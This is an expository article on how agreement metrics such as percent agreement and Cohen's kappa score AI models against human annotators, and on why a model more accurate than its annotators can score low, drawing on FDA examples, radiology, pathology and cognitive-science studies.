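# Human–model agreement metrics when the model may understand the task better

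## Agreement, accuracy and the reference standard

Human–model agreement metrics compare an AI model's output with people's judgements on the same cases. Researchers often score models this way because human judgements are the only answers they have. Suppose a model labels a scan abnormal and three radiologists label it normal. The disagreement lowers the agreement score by the same amount whether the model has raised a false alarm or found an early tumour that all three radiologists missed, because the calculation does not include the patient's actual condition.

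Radiologists do overlook such tumours. In 2026 the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, announced results for REDMOD, a model that looks for early pancreatic cancer in the texture of tissue on CT scans. Doctors had originally read all the scans as normal, but some of the patients were later diagnosed with the disease. REDMOD flagged 73% of these missed cancers, at a median of about 16 months before diagnosis, nearly double the rate of specialists who reviewed the same scans without AI. The test set held 63 such patients and 430 controls, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026). REDMOD also wrongly flagged 19% of cancer-free patients from one outside group of hospitals and 12.5% of those in a public dataset, according to figures from epocrates, a medical information service. Measured against the original readings, all of these flags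 would count as errors, and it took the later diagnoses to show which were correct.

### Terms

An *annotator* is a person, expert or not, who supplies the labels that researchers use to train or check a model. The *true answer* is the correct label for a case, whether or not anyone knows it. *Accuracy* is how often labels match the true answer. *Agreement* is how often two sources of labels match each other, whether or not either is correct. Agreement between human annotators is called *inter-annotator agreement*. Because nobody can look up the true answer, researchers estimate accuracy against a *reference standard*, the best available method for establishing the true answer, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. Even a good reference standard can be imperfect. For example, a cancer diagnosis 16 months after a scan leaves some doubt about how much of the disease was already present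 at the time of the scan.

People can agree closely even when nobody has checked their judgments against such a standard. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, give an example from orthodontics. Researchers had sorted 140 scans of the suture in the roof of the mouth into five stages of maturity. Three experienced orthodontists then classified 30 of the images again, with strong agreement. This shows that trained people see the same thing in the picture, but not whether a patient with no visible suture on the scan really has none. Cardoso and colleagues hold that the method cannot become a gold standard until someone has examined the tissue itself.

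### The formulas on one table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, supplies convenient figures in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In its invented example, 220 patients each undergo a new test and an older, fallible one. With a model in place of the new test and radiologists in place of the old one, the results look like this:

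| | Radiologists: abnormal | Radiologists: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: abnormal** | a = 40 | b = 5 | 45 |
| **Model: normal** | c = 4 | d = 171 | 175 |
| **Total** | 44 | 176 | 220 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which the two match:

(a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = 211/220 = 95.9%.

Some of those matches would occur even if the model's labels had nothing to do with the radiologists'. *Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, adjusts for this:

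κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. To find pₑ, multiply the two parties' rates of saying "abnormal", do the same for "normal", and add the products: (45/220 × 44/220) + (175/220 × 176/220) = 0.677. Kappa is then (0.959 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677) = 0.87. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. A common scale labels anything above 0.80 "very good", although the University of York's statistics notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, treat that scale as a rough guide with little to offer on clinical meaning.

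Two further measures treat the abnormal and normal cases separately. *Positive percent agreement* is the share of the radiologists' abnormal cases that the model also calls abnormal, a/(a + c) = 40/44 = 90.9%. *Negative percent agreement* is the share of their normal cases that the model also calls normal, d/(b + d) = 171/176 = 97.2%. Both measures depend on whose calls form the denominator. If the model's calls are used instead, the radiologists agree with 40 of its 45 abnormal cases, or 88.9%. The FDA therefore asks researchers to state which they used.

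### When positives are rare

If annotators call 5% of cases positive and a model labels every case negative, the model agrees with them 95% of the time. Its negative percent agreement is 100% and its positive percent agreement is 0. Chance agreement is also (0 × 0.05) + (1 × 0.95) = 0.95, so kappa is 0. The York notes give a similar example, in which an observer who always answers "No" matches a colleague on 80% of subjects. Another observer, whose answers partly track the colleague's, also matches on 80%. Kappa is 0 for the first observer and 0.37 for the second.

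Kappa can also be the same for two tests that disagree with the reference in different ways. In another of the FDA's invented examples, two tests each match an older method on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. Test A gives a negative result for 19 of the 59 patients whom the older method calls positive. Test B does so for only one of 41, but gives a positive result for 19 patients whom the older method calls negative. Kappa is 0.78 for both tests because the formula treats the two kinds of disagreement alike. Positive percent agreement is 67.8% for test A and 97.6% for test B, a difference that matters a good deal if the positives are cancers.

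Kappa also falls as one category becomes rare, even if the judges are as good as before. The York notes derive this for two observers who err independently and who are each right with probability q on every case, positive or negative. If p₁ is the true share of positives, then

κ = p₁(1 − p₁) / [q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² + p₁(1 − p₁)].

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, whatever the proportion of positive cases. But their kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are positive, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. Kappa from a study with many sick patients is therefore a poor guide to kappa in mass screening. Positive percent agreement also changes with the proportion of positive cases. In the FDA's 220-patient example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients and changing nothing else lowers it from 90.9% to 76.8%, while overall agreement rises to 97.5%.

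### Accuracy needs a reference standard

The FDA's main rule is that researchers should report sensitivity and specificity only when they compare the new test with a reference standard. *Sensitivity*, a/(a + c), is the share of people with the condition whom the new test detects, and *specificity*, d/(b + d), is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. If the comparison is with anything less than a reference standard, researchers should calculate the same ratios but call them positive and negative percent agreement. The reference standard must also take no account of the new test's result. The guidance is not legally binding and covers only tests with two possible outcomes, but its reasoning applies whether the fallible comparator is a laboratory test or a panel of doctors.

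The FDA also gives the condition of its 220 patients according to a reference standard:

| Model | Radiologists | Patients | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abnormal | abnormal | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| abnormal | normal | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| normal | abnormal | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| normal | normal | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The model and the radiologists give the same wrong answer for seven patients. They disagree on nine others, and the model is right about eight of them. The model's sensitivity is 86.3% (44/51), against 78.4% (40/51) for the radiologists, and its specificity is 99.4%, against 97.6%. In this example, the model is more accurate than the labels used to score it, but no formula applied to the first table could have shown that. A low agreement score would have been just as hard to interpret, because either the model or the radiologists could be wrong. The FDA objects to discrepant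 resolution, the practice of retesting only the cases on which two tests disagree and correcting the table accordingly, because it misses cases like these seven, where both are wrong.

Formal methods were outperforming experts before machine learning existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed research comparing statistical rules with clinicians at predicting outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) excerpts the passage in which he counted 16 to 20 studies and found that in all but one the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later tallied 136 studies. The rule did better in 64, the two were roughly even in 64, and the clinician did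 better in 8. Researchers could tell which did better because they scored both against an outcome, such as the grades a student later earned. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the rule used and more, so the rule's advantage came from how it combined familiar facts. A model that picks up a pattern no radiologist has noticed has a different advantage, which is harder to verify because no expert can yet look at the pattern and vouch for it.

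### Answers, reasons and concepts

Percent agreement and kappa measure how closely a model's answers match people's. Researchers also ask whether the model reaches its answers for the same reasons as people, using the features of a case that experts use. They also ask whether it has the same concepts, with internal features that correspond to human categories. A model can match people on one of these and not on the others.

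Researchers can compare the reasons behind human and model decisions by mapping which parts of an image each relies on. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, had people highlight the parts of photographs that help to identify an object. For each neural network, they then computed which pixels most affected its decision and correlated the two maps. The best-matching network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The match fell steeply among more accurate networks, which relied on different features, such as background textures. Some of these features look dubious as reasons. One type of network often relied on watermarks, which can help identify objects in a collection of web images but are unrelated to the object itself.

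People's reasons vary, which limits the score a model can reach. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs with the regions that four captioning models weighted most heavily. The gaze of two people doing the same task correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27, and the models reached between 47% and 89% of that ceiling. The highest-scoring models had diffuse attention that changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, so a model can score high on this measure even when its attention differs from people's in how it responds to the task.

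Models that write out their reasoning allow a more direct comparison. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, gave four small open models mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The benchmark labelled one exam category 0, which calls for further imaging. One model answered 0 and was marked correct, although its explanation described a normal breast, which would be category 1. A second model also described a normal breast, answered 1 accordingly and was marked wrong. None of the four models did better than always answering with the most common category, so the case is better evidence about the scoring than about what leading models can do.

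Stronger models have shown a related gap. On the CT questions in *DrVD-Bench* (2025), a test of medical image reading, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52% and 71% of diagnoses right, but only 28% of the questions about the lesions that should support a diagnosis. *DrVD-Bench* suggests that models learn to match whole images to labels because their training data pair images with final diagnoses and omit the steps between. Such a gap could come from an accident of the dataset or from real information elsewhere in the image, and comparing reasons cannot show which.

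Mistakes offer indirect evidence about the reasons behind a response. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on distorted pictures. Whether one person misclassified a picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. The features people use apparently overlap more with those other people use than with those the models use.

To study concepts, researchers usually infer categories from judgements of similarity. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, started from 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects. They simulated the same choices for an image-recognition network, VGG-16, by calculating which two of three images produced the most similar internal activations. They then derived the dimensions that best predicted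 each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters found that the human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness or the colour green, or mixed visual features with meaning. Four other networks showed the same pattern. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. They also found that a network's size had essentially no effect on its match with human judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

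*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar experiment that gave a different result with newer kinds of model. The 66 dimensions of two early chatbot-era systems, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. However, Mahner and colleagues calculated the network's choices from its internal activations, whereas the chatbots produced judgements as output. A system that has learned from human writing may give human-like answers about similarity without organising images internally as people do.

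## When human judgement defines the right answer and when it only estimates it

A model can be right when every annotator is wrong only if the label has a true answer that all of them could miss. The argument that this can happen has two premises:

1. *Independence*: the label names a fact that does not depend on the annotators' verdicts.
2. *Evidence*: researchers can learn about that fact from something other than those verdicts.

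If the independence premise holds but the evidence premise does not, a model may be right when every human judge is wrong, and nobody can show it. This could happen with a tumour in a patient whom no doctor biopsies or follows up. If the independence premise fails, the human verdicts define the right answer, so a model that disagrees with all of them is wrong.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an old version of the distinction. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. They disagree about whether the gods love it because it is pious or their love makes it pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses the dialogue to explain what the philosopher Crispin Wright calls the "order of determination". No agreement score can show that order, because both sides expect verdicts to match the facts perfectly.

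### Five labels

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a scale from observable content, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on the annotator's own background and beliefs. Many labels that seem to belong at one end are a mix of both.

Whether a patient has cancer does not seem to depend on what a radiologist reports, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis can be used to check the report. But a biopsy result is also a human judgement. For melanoma, the criterion standard is a pathologist's reading of stained tissue under a microscope, according to *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*. When eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions for *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, all eight agreed on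 only 424. The boundaries between diagnostic categories also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read 20-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths originally called atypical moles.

"Melanoma" can mean a growth that pathologists would call melanoma, or one that would spread if left alone. Whether a growth would spread does not depend on anyone's verdict, but doctors seldom find out because they remove suspicious growths. A model trained on pathologists' labels learns to predict what pathologists would say. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* reports a warning by the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch that such models could make overdiagnosis worse. They propose training models to recognise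 an intermediate category. They also consider disagreement informative, because a patient whose pathologists disagree about an early cancer has more reason to be hopeful than one whose pathologists all call it obvious.

Doctors often define severity grades by what a scan shows, as with the usual grades for arthritis of the knee. A whole panel can overlook a plainly visible bone spur, so a model can correct the panel's grade. But a model that predicts patients' pain better than the grade does has measured something else and has not shown the grade to be wrong. *Response-Dependence Theories* explains that people may pick out redness by how things look and still hold that an object's redness causes it to look that way. Everyone in a room lit by a red lamp can be wrong about the colour of a white wall. Similarly, everyone who reads a scan can be wrong about its grade, because the correct grade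 depends on what a competent reader would see in good conditions. A feature that no reader could ever see therefore has no bearing on the correct grade.

The sentiment of a sentence may be what its writer felt or what readers take from it. If it is what the writer felt, the writer's own report can be used to check annotators' labels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' own labels for their posts, chosen from 27 emotions and "neutral", with labels from outside annotators and language models. Both agreed poorly with the writers, with kappas between 0 and 0.45, but the models did better than the annotators on most emotions. Scoring the models against the annotators' labels would therefore have counted some labels that matched the writer's as errors.

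Whether a comment is offensive depends on how people react to it. If the question is whether one reader finds it offensive, that reader's considered answer is the right answer. But any one member of a group can be wrong about how many people in the group would find it offensive, because that is a fact about the whole group.

A model has the least room to correct a human label when the label records which of two replies a user prefers. The user may click the wrong button, but their settled choice defines the right answer, so a model cannot overrule it. That choice does not establish whether the preferred reply is true. A user may well prefer a confident reply that is false, and the label would then record the preference correctly but mislead anyone who used it to measure accuracy.

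Disagreement among annotators is not enough to show that their judgement defines the right answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that researchers reason in a circle when they take variation as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that assumption to decide how much of the variation is genuine. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends examining where disagreement comes from, such as items that are hard for everyone or systematic differences between annotators. Stable patterns among annotators may point to several coherent interpretations, but they also occur on factual questions, such as how a borderline skin growth will develop. In studies that *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reviews, pathologists who specialise in skin were more likely to call such a growth a thin melanoma, and surgical pathologists were more likely to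 call it a mole.

### Stable opinions and slips

Even when a person's own view settles the answer, a single label can fail to match it, because people misread questions, click carelessly and change their minds. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define an annotator's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers, and count any other answer as a slip.

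To estimate how common slips are, they use items that the same person labelled twice. Suppose there are two possible labels and each answer has probability f of being a slip. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.

Their main dataset holds 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not for Jigsaw, a Google unit. On comments that split annotators about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.176. Slips pull an observed split towards 50–50, and the correction reverses this. If six of ten annotators say "toxic", the share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is

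(0.6 − f) / (1 − 2f) = 0.424/0.648 = 65%.

Gordon and colleagues then compare a model's decision with each annotator's stable opinion instead of with the majority label. They test an ideal model that always gives the majority answer, which would score perfectly in the usual evaluation. On the toxicity data, its ROC AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing) drops from 1 to 0.73. A real toxicity model's ROC AUC drops from 0.97 to 0.73, so it was already close to the best that any single set of decisions could achieve. The ideal model agrees with only 63% of stable opinions on the credibility of articles, but with 99.7% on which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

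The correction is approximate. Some annotators had labelled the same comment three or more times, so Gordon and colleagues could see their usual answers directly. On those comments, the method closed about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and accuracy measured on usual answers. For the many datasets with no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips by predicting each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. On the toxicity data, this gives the ideal model a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73.

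A person's stable opinion can also be wrong. The ideal model scores 91.1% on a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and some of the missing points may come from people who would mistake the same blurred cat for a dog every time. Scoring a model against each person's stable opinion makes sense for toxicity, but for these photographs it would penalise the model for recognising the cat. Likewise, asking a radiologist to read the same scan twice can reveal a careless error, but not a tumour that the radiologist would miss both times.

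### The average opinion of a group

If 60% of women would find a comment toxic, that is a fact about women as a group, which one woman's yes or no can't express. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models estimate such percentages in *From Fallback to Frontline*. For each of 120 comments, at least 50 members of the relevant group had said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did served as the true answer. Other people and several models then estimated that share without seeing the ratings.

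When researchers average k estimates, the expected squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where V is the variance of one estimate and γ is the correlation between the estimators' errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. Human estimates improved quickly at first and then levelled off, as they would if people from the same culture shared some errors. People also tended to underestimate how many members of the group would call a comment toxic. A model's estimates varied much less, and a single one was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings.

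Matching the average of four ratings is a modest standard. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no rating has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of four ratings has a typical error of √(0.24/4), or about 24 percentage points, so a model with an equally large error could meet the standard. With 50 ratings, the typical error is 7 points. The result supports using models when a project can afford only a few labels per item, but it does not show that they can replace a proper survey. Model error also grew as groups became more specific and generally as they became less common. People outperformed most models at identifying the comments on which men and non-binary people differ.

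*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage on a different task. In the study, 555 Americans rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Of the later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

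However, the models had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is a person's report of a shared norm. If it is partly a personal opinion, some participants were counted as "inaccurate" only because their opinions were unusual. The models also made some odd errors, such as GPT-4.5's prediction of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7.

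When the right answer is a group's average opinion, showing that a model is right and its annotators are wrong requires a larger sample of the same group. The model can be right about the average even when every annotator on a small panel is wrong, but it cannot be right if it disagrees with the average of the whole group's verdicts, because that average is the right answer.

### Human-likeness as a target

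Researchers sometimes want a model to respond as people do, including making the same mistakes. A designer who uses a model to predict how readers will see a chart needs it to misread whatever they would misread. In these cases the human response is the true answer, so agreement is the right thing to measure, and a model that is more accurate than people may deserve a low score.

Raw agreement still needs a correction, because two judges who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore measures *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong. On silhouette images, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks of the time 54%, so if their errors were independent, a person and a network would both be right or both be wrong on (0.75 × 0.54) + (0.25 × 0.46) = 52% of the images.

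In one test, people and networks identified objects in pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, whose developers modelled it on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the shape-and-texture pictures or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks made less human-like errors.

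Brain recordings show a similar divergence. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez et al., 2023) used 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The networks that were better at classifying photographs tended to predict the neurons' activity less well. In a 2025 follow-up, Linsley and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, more accurate networks tended to be better models of the neurons up to about 70% classification accuracy, and worse ones above it. In the 2023 experiments, however, networks given extra training to rely on the parts of images people find informative predicted the neurons' activity better than any of the others, without losing accuracy.

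Language models diverged from human readers in much the same way. People take longer to read words they do not expect, so psychologists compare reading times with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the next word. Early studies found that models that predicted the next word better also fitted reading times better. But *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that, across 13 models from two families, larger models predicted text better and reading times worse, partly because their surprisal values underpredicted how long people spend on names. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) varied model size and amount of training separately and found that the fit usually peaked after about two billion tokens, or word fragments,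 of training text.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the gap to memory. A model that has memorized Elvis Presley's birthplace assigns a high probability to the word "Tupelo" where many readers would not expect it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. Models also have exact access to earlier parts of a text that readers have begun to forget. Consistent with this explanation, several studies found that limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times.

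Some recent models combine high accuracy with human-like errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models to identify 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also about as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human level. Geirhos and colleagues had seen accuracy and human-likeness rise together on silhouettes in particular, so the result may not extend to other kinds of image.

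### The case for keeping human judgement as the standard

Research on search engines offers a strong case for human judges. Developers test a search engine by having assessors mark which documents are relevant to a query. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites Clarke and Dietz, who hold that only people can determine relevance in a way that reflects real-world usefulness. It also cites Soboroff, who holds that relevance depends on the searcher's whole state of mind, which changes during the search. If they are right, relevance depends on human judgement, and no separate fact could make a model right when everyone disagrees with it.

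*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) adds a practical objection. If a language model decides which documents count as relevant, a better search engine is penalised whenever it finds a relevant document that the model missed. And if a superhuman judge existed, developers would build it into the search engine, which would then be evaluated by one of its own components.

These arguments make the person searching the authority on what is relevant, and that person is usually not the assessor. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* acknowledges that assessors make mistakes, and that a second assessor with the same need would score less than perfectly against the first. An answer key written by people therefore also penalises a search engine that is better than they are. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* regards tests with real users as the most faithful kind. A model might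 predict what those users will find useful better than a hired assessor can, and the users' behaviour would show whether it does. Without such evidence, the objection about the answer key still counts against replacing the assessors' verdicts with a model's.

People's judgements can matter for reasons other than accuracy. Amin and colleagues note that some high-stakes decisions call for the direct participation of those affected, even if a model could estimate their average view more precisely. For example, an accurate forecast of a vote does not justify cancelling it. People also have to decide what a label should mean. Whether pathologists should adopt a category between mole and melanoma depends partly on what patients and doctors would do with the diagnosis. But if pathologists define melanoma by whether a growth would spread, their readings of the tissue become estimates of whether it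 would, and a model's estimates may be better.

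## How agreement scores behave when the model is more accurate than the humans

When annotators are only estimating the true answer, as radiologists do when they look for a tumour, a model can become better at the task than they are. Simple arithmetic shows how this affects its agreement score.

### One score with two explanations

Let m be the model's accuracy and h the annotator's, on cases where the answer is yes or no. With only two possible labels, the two agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other on the same case no more or less likely, both are right on a share mh of the cases and both are wrong on a share (1 − m)(1 − h). Therefore

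agreement = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h).

If the annotator is right 80% of the time, a perfect model agrees with the annotator on 80% of cases. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees on (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74%.

In practice, errors often overlap. If w is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then both are right on a share m + h − 1 + w, and

agreement = m + h − 1 + 2w.

A model can therefore raise its score by making the annotator's mistakes, without becoming any more accurate:

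| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with an 80% annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Errors independent of the annotator's | 90% | 74% |
| Errors independent of the annotator's | 80% | 68% |
| Shares half of the annotator's mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Copies every one of the annotator's mistakes | 80% | 100% |

Overlap between the model's errors and the humans' can raise agreement substantially, as in the FDA's example of 220 invented patients. The model is right about 212 of them (96.4%) and the radiologists about 205 (93.2%). If their errors were independent, they would agree on 90.0% of patients and would both be wrong about fewer than one. Instead, both are wrong about seven, which raises their agreement to 95.9%.

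Swapping m and h leaves the first formula unchanged, so agreement of 74% could come from a 90% model and an 80% annotator, or from an 80% model and a 90% annotator. The FDA guidance describes the same problem for medical tests. When a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect one, there is "no statistical solution" for telling which is more accurate.

Outside information can sometimes settle the matter. The FDA accepts that, in rare circumstances, researchers can estimate a new test's accuracy without a reference standard because earlier studies have established how accurate the older test is in similar patients. With h known and errors independent, the formula gives

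m = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1),

which for 74% agreement with an 80% annotator is 0.54/0.6 = 90%. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If nobody knows how far the errors overlap, the same 74% fits any model accuracy from 54% to 94%. The model would be at the bottom of that range if it made all the annotator's mistakes and others of its own, and at the top if the two were never wrong about the same case.

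### Inter-annotator agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Many researchers have nonetheless treated inter-annotator agreement as the highest score a model could reach, because they assumed a computer cannot do better than people who disagree among themselves. Suppose two annotators choose between two possible labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%. A model whose errors are also independent exceeds 68% if it is more accurate than the annotators, so a model that scores 68% is about as accurate as one annotator.

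A perfect model can also score below inter-annotator agreement. If two annotators are each 80% accurate and make more than half of their mistakes on the same cases, they agree with each other on more than 80% of cases, while the perfect model agrees with each of them on only 80%. If radiologists tend to overlook the same faint tumours, a model that finds them all could score lower than a second radiologist.

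Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the claim that inter-annotator agreement is a ceiling on machine performance. They collected six explicit statements of the claim, some by prominent researchers. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They found six papers reporting 20 systems that had scored above inter-annotator agreement, on tasks such as recognising medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in real trials. The median score was 0.84 for these systems and 0.75 for the annotators.

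Those comparisons are rather loose because most of the systems' scores are *F1*, not kappa. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positives that are positive in the reference labels) and recall (the share of the reference positives that the model finds). It is equivalent to kappa when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases in a text. On a yes-or-no task, kappa is lower than F1, so comparing a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa favours the model.

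In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to compare a model's agreement with annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other, using the same measures for both. Each case had a single feature x, and each of two annotators said yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases, a simple statistical model learned from those labels, and both annotators then labelled 100 test cases. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.67 between the model and an annotator and 0.58 between the two annotators. Kappa was 0.35 between the model and an annotator and 0.16 between the annotators.

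The model agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other because it always gave the more likely answer. At x = 1, for example, each annotator answers yes 73% of the time. A model that always outputs yes agrees with either of them 73% of the time, but they agree with each other only 61% of the time. The same reasoning applies to one person who labels everything twice, so a person's agreement with their own earlier answers is not an upper limit on a model's agreement with that person either.

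Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds for saying yes differed, how noisy the model's answers were and whether the model lacked a feature that the annotators used. The model outscored the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a threshold between theirs and so was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where it scored lower, it lacked a feature that the annotators used. Older language software usually lacked such features, which may help explain why the ceiling claim seemed right for so long.

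These simulated cases have no true answer apart from what the annotators tend to say, so the simulations refute the ceiling claim without showing that a model that exceeds inter-annotator agreement is right. As an example of the claim's practical harm, Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had reached inter-annotator agreement on older datasets, but those datasets could have supported further progress.

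### The limit for correlations

Similar reasoning applies when annotators give scores on a scale and researchers measure correlation. Suppose each reader's score is the true value plus an independent error, and that the errors of the two readers are equally large on average. If V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors, the correlation between the two readers is

r = V / (V + E),

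and the correlation between the true values and one reader's scores is √r. If two readers correlate at 0.64, a perfect model therefore correlates with one reader at no more than √0.64 = 0.8.

If each reader correlates with the true values at 0.8, a model that correlates with them at 0.9 would correlate with a reader at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is higher than the correlation between two readers, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, though it may look mediocre on its own. Comparing the model with the average of four readers raises the correlation a perfect model would reach from 0.8 to 0.94, because some of the readers' errors cancel out.

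A model that correlates with one reader at well above 0.8 has probably learned some of that reader's errors, unless the sample is so small that the result is luck. If the readers share errors, part of their 0.64 correlation with each other comes from those errors, and even a perfect model would correlate with either reader at less than 0.8.

### Scores that come from the annotators' errors

A model that outscores people may have learned to imitate mistakes in the labels. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, raised this possibility about a dataset of 343 web pages that several people had rated for controversy. To simulate a person's score, he randomly drew one of each page's labels as the prediction, then drew again for the correct answer. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median ROC AUC was 0.852, and 90% of the results lay between 0.818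 and 0.884. The best published classifier had already reached 0.856.

Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score on this dataset without more labels, because a classifier that beats a reasonable simulation of a person may be learning noise. A perfect classifier would also beat the simulated person, so a higher score alone is not evidence of noise. But 343 pages with disputed labels are too few to show which explanation is correct, so collecting more labels is sensible.

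Annotators' random errors usually lower a model's measured accuracy because the model cannot predict them, but errors with a pattern can raise it. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) explains this in discussing earlier experiments. If an annotator uses one category too often, a classifier trained on that annotator's labels learns to do the same, and the test then counts some of their shared mistakes as correct. In another experiment, a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with someone else's. Testing a model on labels from new people can expose habits peculiar to one annotator, but not mistakes that a whole profession makes.

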